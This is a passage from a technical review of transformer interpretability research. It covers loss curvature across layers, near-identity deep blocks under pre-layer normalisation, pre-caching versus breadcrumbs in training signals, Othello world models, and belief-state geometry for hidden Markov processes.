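Steering experiments, in which researchers add a vector to a model's state to change its behaviour, provide independent evidence that the matrix describes something real. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same matrix and uses it to choose the vector. One aim was to make "runs" more likely relative to "run" while disturbing the probabilities of unrelated tokens as little as possible. Compared with a version of the method that weights all directions equally, using the matrix reduced the disturbance at the same change in verb form by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B.

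Wang and colleagues also report that the correction matters most in early and middle layers, where they find the curvature to be strongly uneven. This can be consistent with a gap that widens towards the output, because curvature can be uneven in more than one way. In an invented example, an early layer has curvatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a late layer has 100, 80, 60 and 0.01. One direction dominates the early layer, whose effective rank is 1.2, against 2.9 for the late layer. Yet the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature is 100 in the early layer and 10,000 in the late one. The effective rank and the gap can therefore both grow with depth, as Mudarisov and colleagues found. The two teams also studied different parts of the state, as Wang and colleagues changed the vector at one position and Mudarisov and colleagues considered all positions up to the target.

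There is also some evidence that layers differ less than the general trend suggests. Mudarisov and colleagues compressed models by setting the number of directions in each layer according to its curvature. In several small and medium models, this worked better than giving every layer the same number. The advantage was smaller in some Llama and Gemma models, whose layers had similar curvatures.

### What a null direction can still do

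A small step along a null direction barely changes the loss, but a longer one can raise it substantially. If the first logit in the two-number example were $2h_1 + h_2^2$, then $h_2$ would still have zero curvature at $(0,0)$. A step of 0.2 along it would raise the loss by about 0.0002 nats, but a step of 2 would raise it by 1.3. In practice, Mudarisov and colleagues found that their estimates ranked the effects of steps less accurately as the steps got longer, even along the most sensitive directions.

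A direction can also be null for one target and important for another. If the prediction at a second position has logits $(0, 2h_2)$, its curvature is 0 along $h_1$ and 1 along $h_2$, the reverse of the first prediction. Curvatures are never negative, so they can't cancel when we add the two matrices, and the sum has no null direction. In a real middle layer, a direction is null for the whole next-token loss only if it is null for every prediction the state can still affect. Mudarisov and colleagues fix a single target position, so they may class a feature as null although the network computes it for use at a later position (pre-caching).

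Finally, $K_\ell$ depends on the trained weights of the later layers. If the readout were $(2h_2, 0)$ instead of $(2h_1, 0)$, the sensitive and null directions would swap. The loss could be the same either way, as with rotations of the residual stream, so $K_\ell$ describes one trained network rather than a result that training had to produce.

### Why a deep block can be close to the identity

So far, the states near the output look more tightly constrained than those in the middle. But there is also a well-known argument that the deeper layers of current models do less. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute this to pre-layer normalisation, the usual arrangement in language models. Each block makes a rescaled copy of the residual stream, computes on the copy, and adds the result to the original stream, which keeps its full size. With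 $x_\ell$ for the stream, $\mathrm{LN}$ for the rescaling and $f$ for the attention or feed-forward part,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)), \qquad \frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}}{\partial x_\ell}.$$

The rescaling divides by $\sigma_\ell$, the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. If the stream is ten times as large, a given change in it changes the rescaled copy a tenth as much, so the second term is a tenth of the size. As $\sigma_\ell$ grows, the derivative approaches $I$, the derivative of a block that leaves the stream unchanged.

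The stream grows because blocks keep adding to it. If 100 blocks each add an unrelated vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the variances add up to 100 and $\sigma$ reaches 10. If all 100 add the same vector, $\sigma$ reaches 100. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) concludes that after $L$ unrelated contributions of length 1, the next block needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what is already there. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same effect as a rotation. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 11 degrees when the stream has length 5, but by only about 1 degree when it has length 50.

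Blocks could compensate by producing larger outputs, and *Learning in Compact Spaces* reports that outputs grow. It is less clear how far they compensate. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, the variance of the stream rose substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and feed-forward outputs rose only moderately.

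Sun and colleagues bound the growth of the variance as follows:

$$\sigma^2_{\ell} = \sigma^2_{1}\,\Theta\!\left(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". Their abstract describes the growth as exponential, but the lemma only places it between linear and exponential. The recursion behind it adds an amount proportional to $\sigma_k$ to the variance at each layer, which makes $\sigma$ grow linearly and the variance quadratically, as in the example of 100 identical vectors. Exponential growth would require the blocks' outputs to grow in proportion to the stream.

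The difference matters for the next step, a bound on how much the whole stack can magnify a change in its input:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\|_2 \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_\ell}+\frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right).$$

$y_L$ is the output of the stack, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the size of the weights, which the derivation assumes to be the same in all layers. If $\sigma_\ell^2$ grows exponentially with depth, the product levels off at a constant, and Sun and colleagues conclude that very deep layers are nearly identity maps. If it grows quadratically, the product doesn't level off, and for $\sigma_\ell = \ell$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0$ it is exactly $L$. A run of deep blocks then need not be close to the identity, even if each block is. In a stack of 100 layers, the bound allows block 99 to depart from the identity by only about 1%, but blocks 50 to 99 together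 could still double the size of a change in their input. For linear growth the paper states a bound proportional to $L$, but its proof uses $\ell$ where it should use $\sigma_\ell = \sqrt{\ell}$, and the corrected product grows much faster.

### How close are trained blocks to the identity?

In a 12-layer LLaMA-style model with 130 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found that the variance in the last layer rose as high as 175 over 10,000 training steps, which makes $\sigma$ about 13, while the early layers stayed fairly stable. They also plotted the derivatives of the blocks in LLaMA2-7B, and the off-diagonal entries shrank with depth. The plots show averages over tokens, so they don't establish that the derivatives approach the identity for individual tokens. If an entry is +0.5 for one token and −0.5 for another, the average is zero even though the block has a strong effect on both.

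Comparing the stream before and after a few layers avoids that problem. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers had states within an angular distance of 0.2 of the preceding layer's. That is 36 degrees on the scale Sun and colleagues use, which is still a sizeable turn. The distances in the last third of LLaMA2-13B were much closer to zero, and deleting a single deep layer often reduces these models' accuracy only a little.

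Their best evidence for the cause is a pair of 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they apply normalisation. With pre-layer normalisation, neighbouring states became more alike with depth. With post-layer normalisation, which rescales the stream after each addition and so stops it from growing, the early layers were similar and the later layers became more distinct. The two models had the same training objective and reached almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 26.73 and 26.95. So at this size, the next-token loss can't explain the small changes in the late layers. The comparison doesn't extend to larger models, because the post-normalised models with 250 million parameters or more failed to train, with perplexities above 1,300.

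### Scaling down the block's input

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled copy in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Layer 4 then works on a copy half the usual size and layer 16 on one a quarter of the usual size, so they add less to the stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance below about 25 and lowered the perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Neighbouring layers also became less alike.

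These are substantial gains, but the derivation doesn't explain them well. In the last of the 12 layers, $\sigma$ drops from about 13 to 5, which on its own should move the block away from the identity, but the scaling also divides the block's input by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. With the same weights, the part of the derivative that differs from the identity would be divided by about 17 instead of 13, leaving the block slightly closer to the identity than before. If late blocks do more after the change, training must be giving them different weights.

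It's uncertain whether LayerNorm Scaling makes later layers do more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied it to models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers instead of increasing the use of later ones. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each depth. Ordinary pre-normalised models in the same comparison improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Their loss would have stopped falling much sooner if the additional layers had no effect on the prediction.

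### Tighter states, smaller updates

Whether the loss constrains a layer less with depth depends on whether we mean the state that reaches the layer or the change the layer makes. If every block after layer 25 were exactly the identity, the state at layer 25 would be the final state, so the predictions would determine as much about one as about the other. Near-identity blocks therefore tie the states before them more closely to the output. The loss does not constrain late states less, and the widening gap between sensitive and null directions suggests that it constrains them more.

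In pre-normalised models, each late block tends to change the residual stream by a small fraction of its size, and the loss doesn't require a large change from a block if the state already supports a good prediction. But small updates don't mean that the training signal fails to reach these blocks. The gradient for a block's weights arrives at the block's output from the layers above, so it doesn't shrink just because the block's own derivative is near the identity. That derivative affects the gradient passed to the layers below, and its identity term lets that gradient through. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the related point that the size of the stream has little effect on what the next block computes but does affect the gradients.

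The signal from the output doesn't have to fade in the middle layers either, but any single prediction constrains the state less there than in the late layers. Fewer directions stand out for their effect on the loss, they usually differ less from the rest, and many later layers remain that could use the state in different ways. However, a middle-layer state can also affect predictions at many later positions, whereas a state above the last attention layer can affect only the prediction at its own position. Adding up the curvature of the loss over all those predictions could show that middle-layer states are more constrained than late ones. Mudarisov and colleagues measured one target at a time, so their results can't settle this.

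## Why do layers compute features that the next token does not need?

Training can favour a feature that doesn't help predict the next token, because the direct signal from that prediction is only one of three parts of the gradient. Rofin and colleagues measured how much the other two parts, pre-cached and shared, contribute to such features. They call a feature useless for the next token if at least one optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it.

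### Splitting the training signal

The split relies on a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged when the model runs but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $i$, and apply a stop-gradient to the state $h_{\ell,i}$. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with the stop-gradient in place. The two losses are equal, but the gradient of $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ leaves out every path through $h_{\ell,i}$. Subtracting one gradient from the other therefore isolates the signal that passes through that state:

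$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}},\\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right),\\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}.
\end{aligned}$$

When we add the three, the stop-gradient terms cancel and leave the full gradient. (Predictions made before position $i$ can't depend on $h_{\ell,i}$, so they contribute only to the shared part.)

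A toy model has a single weight $a$ and two positions, with inputs 1 and 2. The state at each position is $a$ times the input. The output at position 1 is the state there, and its target is 1. The output at position 2 is the sum of both states, as if attention had fetched the earlier one, and its target is 5. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both positions. With $a = 1$, the outputs are 1 and 3, so the first is correct and the second is too low by 2. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $-2 \times (1+2) = -6$. For the state at position 1, the direct part (through the output at position 1) is 0, the pre-cached part (through the output at position 2) is $-2$, and the shared part (through the state at position 2) is $-4$. A training step increases $a$, so the state at position 1 grows even though the prediction there was already correct. Most of the gradient comes from the computation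 at position 2, which uses the same weight.

Above the last attention layer there is no pre-cached part, but the shared part can be present at any depth.

### A task that needs pre-caching

Training without a signal is one way to find out what it does. Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each prediction's loss to the states at other positions. Later positions can still read the earlier states, but training no longer adjusts those states to make them more useful to later positions. Rofin and colleagues combined this with "untied" training, in which the model uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. This prevents either stretch of text from affecting the weights used for the other.

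They tested two-layer transformers on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Both begin with ten random tokens. In Majority, the model then has to continue with whichever token has been most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, it has to continue with the token that most often came directly after an "A". Suppose the random part is

A B C A B A C A B B.

"B" follows "A" three times and "C" follows it once, so the answer is "B". A transformer can find it in two steps. At each position, the first layer attends to the previous token and records whether it was an "A". At the end of the random part, the second layer attends to the positions that follow an "A" and counts how often each token appears there.

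At the fifth token, a "B", the mark says "the preceding token is A". It can't help predict the sixth token, which is random, so no predictor can do better than a probability of one third for each candidate. The mark first helps with the next token at the tenth position, where it shows whether the tenth token itself followed an "A" and so counts towards the answer. That gives the model a direct signal there, which the shared weights could carry to earlier positions. But a mark on one token reveals little about the answer without the marks on the others, so this signal is probably weak. The loss on the answer can reward the earlier marks themselves only if it reaches back through attention. The accuracies on the first token of the answer, averaged over ten random seeds, fit this reasoning:

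| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic models do better than guessing on Conditioned Majority but don't learn to solve it. Majority is different because its feature, the most frequent token so far, gives the whole answer at the tenth token, and a single attention layer can compute it. The weights that compute this feature at the tenth token also compute it at earlier tokens, where it has no immediate use.

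### Crediting a feature to its sources

Ablation shows whether a task needs a signal, but not how much that signal contributed to a feature in an ordinary training run. For this, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a linear probe for the feature, and take the probe's direction $w$ as the feature's direction in the finished model. They then repeat the whole run with the same random seed and the same order of data. At each step, they compare the feature's current strength with its final strength:

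$$R = \tfrac12\left(w\cdot h_{\ell,i}^{\text{now}} - w\cdot h_{\ell,i}^{\text{final}}\right)^2.$$

The influence of a part of the signal is the dot product of that part with the gradient of $R$ with respect to the weights. Training moves against the loss gradient, so a positive influence means that this part is moving the feature towards its final form. Adding up the influences over all steps gives each part's approximate share in producing the feature. (The models use the Adam optimiser, which works with running averages of the gradient, so the method keeps a separate average for each part.)

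In Majority, the shared part contributes most while the tokens are random, and the direct part contributes most from the tenth token, where the feature starts to matter. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part produces the mark in the untied model, as expected, but the ordinary model shows no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model learned a less robust shortcut through the shared weights. So the evidence that this task needs pre-caching comes from the failure of myopic training, and a model with the pre-cached signal available may still solve the task in another way.

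### Relevant and irrelevant squares in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and the current board determines which moves are legal. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves alone, then look for a representation of the board inside them. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about five million randomly generated games. They counted an occupied square as relevant if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal next moves. The same square might be irrelevant on turn 20 and relevant on turn 21.

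They measured the influences for the 16 central squares at every fourth turn and report these 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the signal | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The model learns the irrelevant squares through the pre-cached and shared signals, and the shared signal seems to be larger. This makes sense if the network runs one procedure for working out a square's colour on every turn, whether or not the colour matters then. Relevant squares also get the direct signal, and their combined influence is clearly higher. These results come from one training run, so the intervals don't measure how much the influences would vary between runs.

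Linear probes recovered relevant squares better than irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues think the deepest layers probably follow the direct signal more closely. The architecture partly supports this, because later positions have fewer chances to read states in higher layers. But that limit doesn't apply to the shared part, so it can't fully explain the gap. Late layers may also be turning the board into a list of legal moves, which no longer requires the irrelevant squares.

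A myopic Othello model trained less stably than a non-myopic one, never matched its performance, and represented the board much worse. So pre-caching may matter more than its modest influence in the table suggests, perhaps because the relevant squares also depend on earlier steps that only later positions use.

### Fragile world models

These results help explain a dispute about whether such models have learned the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learn the board, because their internal features could be matched to it without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. But a model can represent the board without consistently relying on it.

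Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model has recovered the rules of a game like this if it allows exactly the legal next moves in every possible state. Nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the columns were 1,000 discs high, a model that ignored the board and gave every column a probability of one seventh would choose a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two boards can allow the same moves for a long time before the difference between them affects which moves are legal, and a good predictor must distinguish them somewhere in its internal state. The theory of belief states develops this idea further.

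Their tests therefore used longer continuations. Two openings that lead to the same board should allow the same moves from then on, and openings that lead to different boards should eventually allow different moves. An Othello model trained on tournament games did badly on both tests, and failed immediately when the researchers forced it off its preferred moves. The researchers also ran the tests on taxi directions in Manhattan, where such failures can have practical effects. A transformer trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another valid one.

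*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that transformers pretrained on Othello are especially likely to treat different boards alike if the boards have the same legal next moves. The experiment gave each board a random label, trained models on a small number of examples, and checked which boards they treated alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer without Othello pretraining scored 0.84 for telling different boards apart. After pretraining, it scored 0.62. A model trained to output the board itself often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the right one.

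The split of the training signal predicts this pattern. Squares that affect the next move get an additional signal, so the model represents them better, and later training on a small dataset can make more use of them. The model still represents the irrelevant squares, which is why probes find them. But the split doesn't explain why a model trained on random synthetic games did well on both of the 2024 tests, despite having the same next-token loss as the tournament model. The choice of games must therefore matter too. In random games every legal move has a real chance of being next, whereas in tournament games the loss depends mostly on which moves good players choose.

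### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

Language models also hold information about tokens beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) predicted GPT-J-6B's later tokens from single hidden states, and at some layers the predictions matched the model's own output more than 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features for later use even though they don't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are best for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later.

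The pre-caching hypothesis involves a possible trade-off, which also came up in online discussion of *How LLMs are and are not myopic*: a network with limited capacity might accept a slightly worse prediction now for a larger gain later. Wu and colleagues first showed that a transformer can learn to prepare for the future when the task rewards it. At each position $n$, their model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and has to output

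$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The model must copy the current number when the switch is 0 and sum $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is 1. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ doesn't help with the output at position $n$, but later positions can use it. If the first layer computes this sine at every position, the second layer only has to add up ten of them. Otherwise, the second layer must compute all ten sines at once.

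Probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the states after the first layer, as this method requires. With a switch that was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even with a switch that was on only 1% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. At that setting, the ordinary model computes each sine even though there's a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) that no later position will need it.

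The results on text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch. Validation loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model therefore obtained about 94% of the benefit of context, even though training had never adjusted its states for later use. In another test, a second network read the past states of the ordinary model but was trained only for its own next-token predictions. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model seems to give up very little at the current position to prepare for later ones.

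These findings favour the breadcrumbs explanation in a small model. In the Pythia family, the loss gap grew with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. But the Pythia models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began. The growing gap could partly reflect how much a larger model loses when myopic training disrupts its existing circuits, rather than how much it would have needed pre-caching from the start.

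### Simple stories and syntax

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap on TinyStories, a collection of generated children's stories. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token passages with ten random seeds. The average loss was 2.53 (a perplexity of about 13) with ordinary training and 3.29 (about 27) with myopic training.

The probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and grammatical roles, such as subject or object, changed little. For both, direct influence was significantly greater than pre-cached influence in all four layers. That seems reasonable, because knowing that the current word is an adjective already helps predict the next word. Pre-cached influence was greater than direct influence in the two middle layers for a different feature, how far through the original story the passage came from. The pre-cached influence on this feature emerged partway through training,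 which may mark the formation of a circuit that uses it.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their loss gap of 0.76 is strong evidence that blocking the gradient harms prediction, but the size of the effect is less certain, because a similar intervention by Wu and colleagues raised GPT-2's loss by only 0.12. The two experiments used different models, texts and amounts of training, and they may also have blocked the gradient differently. In Wu and colleagues' version, the weights that prepare earlier states for attention still learn from later predictions. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that preparation step, which would deprive those weights of most of this signal. Part of the 0.76 gap could then come from poorly trained attention, in addition to the absence of pre-cached features.

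### Measuring a finished model

Repeating the training of a large language model to trace its features would be far too expensive. Rofin and colleagues instead derived an approximation that needs only the finished model. Remove feature $w$ from the state at position $i$, and let $d_j$ be the KL divergence between the original and the changed prediction at position $j$. Then

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i} d_j}{d_i}.$$

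If the removal changes the immediate prediction by 0.02 nats and each of nine later predictions by 0.01, $Q$ is $0.09/0.02 = 4.5$. If the model fits the data perfectly and the change is small, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the trained weights. $Q$ can't show which signal created the feature earlier in training. A feature could first develop because it helped predict the next token and later help mainly with distant predictions, and $Q$ would reflect only the later role.

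The measurement includes effects on later positions, which the curvature of a single prediction leaves out. Rofin and colleagues applied it to layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they chose passages that activated it strongly, set the feature to zero where it peaked, and tracked the predictions over ten further tokens. They dropped features with little total effect over those tokens, which left 14,565 of 16,384. A feature whose only use comes 50 tokens later would have been dropped or counted as direct.

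The values of $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were overrepresented at both ends. A feature for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had the lowest value, and one for terms in class and method definitions had the highest. Strengthening high-$Q$ features also made the model produce more code and punctuation. Code plausibly needs more pre-caching, since a program's structure at one point can determine what has to come much later. But $Q$ can also be very large because its denominator is tiny. If a program's syntax allows only one next token, removing almost any feature will barely affect that prediction, so even moderate effects later on will give a very high $Q$.

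### Look-ahead without pre-caching

If pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead, the features with a high $Q$ should be the ones that predict future tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from Gemma's layer-15 states to tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, keeping the model's output step fixed. They measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the map relied on most. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance. The maps relied more on features that mattered for the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts. For example, a feature for a legal topic could make legal vocabulary more likely both at the next position and five positions later.

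Pre-caching could still be important, because a model can prepare for a later prediction without already encoding what that prediction will be. In Conditioned Majority, the mark at the fifth token is useful only later, but a linear map could predict very little about the eventual answer from it, because the answer depends on marks at several positions that attention has not yet combined. Features that track the structure of a program could be similar.

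Rofin and colleagues also infer that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning, but their test can't establish this. If a model has chosen a word to end a sentence with, that choice may already affect the next word. The feature for the planned word would then have a direct training signal and possibly a low $Q$, so it would count as a breadcrumb even though the model was using it to plan. A correlation over thousands of features could also miss a few that represent plans. Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through its intermediate features, has found individual cases of planning.

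Probing results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, found that a model's states on the prompt predict properties of its whole response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. They interpret this as planning, but hard questions tend to need long answers, so a probe could predict the length from the difficulty alone. Xu (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed states during written-out reasoning and found that precise planning extended only a short way ahead. A model may therefore represent general properties of its answer long before it determines the steps. To show that a model plans, a researcher would have to change its representation of a future word and check whether the words leading up to it change to fit.

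## Can a layer's content be predicted in advance from the objective and the data?

If researchers know the process that generates a text, they can predict much of what a trained transformer will represent, including the geometric shape its activations will form. The best-developed theory of this kind deals with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a set of internal states, and at each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best they can do is keep a list of probabilities for the states, called the belief state, and update it after every token.

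### One Bayesian update

Take a process with two states, A and B. At each step it emits a 0 or a 1, then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. In A the token is 0 with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.2. Multiplying these gives the joint probability of emitting a 0 and making each move, with rows for the old state and columns for the new one:

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

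If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, the belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the sum of the numbers in the numerator. Start from (0.5, 0.5) and observe a 0. The numerator is (0.37, 0.13), which sums to 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). A second 0 raises the belief in A to 0.835. A 1 in its place would lower it to 0.43. The order matters too, since 1 followed by 0 gives 0.57, so an observer can't simply count the tokens.

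In this process, the probability that the next token is 0 equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A. A network that represents one therefore also represents the other, so finding the belief inside it would prove little. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. The process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next token is the random bit. If the observer sees "10" instead, the random bit was either the 1 or the 0, with equal probability. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 following "01" and has only a 25% chance of being 0 following "10".

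A recurrent network, whose only memory is its current state, has to keep these histories apart. If it gave them the same state, it would have to make the same predictions from then on, and some of those would be wrong. A transformer is less constrained, because a later position can attend to earlier ones and recompute the belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is "much less obvious" for transformers, and hypothesize that the belief state is present somewhere across the layers at each position. Training can put it there through the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient.

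### Looking for the predicted shape

A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs that follow all possible token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens, then used linear regression to predict the three state probabilities from the 64 numbers in its final residual vector. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training, and a regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

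But Mess3 has the same weakness as the two-state example, because a linear map converts its beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. The harder test used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token distribution. The regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers into one. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

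After the last attention layer, a distinction that doesn't affect the next token has no use at its own position, so the theory allows the network to drop it. But this means the theory predicted the content of the whole stack, not of any particular layer.

The loss doesn't require the representation to be linear either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. This is another case where different internal computations give the same predictions, so the linear form must come from training.

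### What one attention layer can compute

To predict an individual layer's content, we have to add the architecture to the calculation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, did this for a transformer with a single layer. Exact Bayesian updating is sequential, since the effect of each token depends on the belief before it. But what a first-layer attention head reads from a position depends only on the token there, and the head adds these contributions together. They therefore calculated the belief an observer would reach by treating each token as separate evidence and adding up the corrections:

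$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state after $d$ tokens and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$.

In the two-state process, a 0 that has just appeared raises the belief in A by 0.24. A 0 from one step earlier counts for 0.8 times as much, because the process may have switched since then, and each further step multiplies its effect by 0.8 again. The sums compare with exact updating as follows:

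| Tokens seen | Belief in A, added up | Belief in A, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 0 0 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| 0 0 0 | 1.086 | 0.862 |

The last sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. The feed-forward part that follows attention has to correct it.

For Mess3, the theory implies that attention weights should be multiplied by $1-3x$ with each step back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in trained models, and the activations after attention formed the predicted fractal, which differs from the fractal of exact beliefs. The embeddings and the vectors that attention moves also matched the predictions, except for the size of the first two embeddings.

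An even better test uses processes with $x$ above one third. The factor is then negative, so the contributions should alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. As expected, models with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. In models with two heads, the heads wrote in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern.

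This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to using the data, the loss and the architecture to derive what a layer computes, but the derivation stops halfway through the layer. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as a smooth warping from the approximate beliefs to the exact ones, but they don't derive how it does this. The predicted geometry also fits less well when a single token nearly identifies the hidden state or nearly rules one state out. And with only one layer, the input and output of the feed-forward step are both known. In a deeper model, many sequences of intermediate states could lead to the same final belief.

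### Several hidden processes at once

Most text depends on many things that change separately, such as the topic and the grammar of the current sentence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, imitated this by running five independent processes and combining their outputs into one token. The model received each of the 432 possible combinations as an arbitrary number, which gave no sign that the token had parts.

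Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs vary in only $5 \times 2 = 10$. Both contain the same information when the processes are independent. In a trained four-layer model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, while the joint form would have needed 135. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had run.

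They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are genuine ends up with correlated beliefs about the five processes. Representing the beliefs separately loses this correlation, so the best possible prediction requires more dimensions. The models still compressed their states to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded them only later, when there was enough noise. The optimum of the loss therefore can't explain the early preference for separate beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues attribute this preference to a bias of the architecture, and they found similar but less consistent results in recurrent networks.

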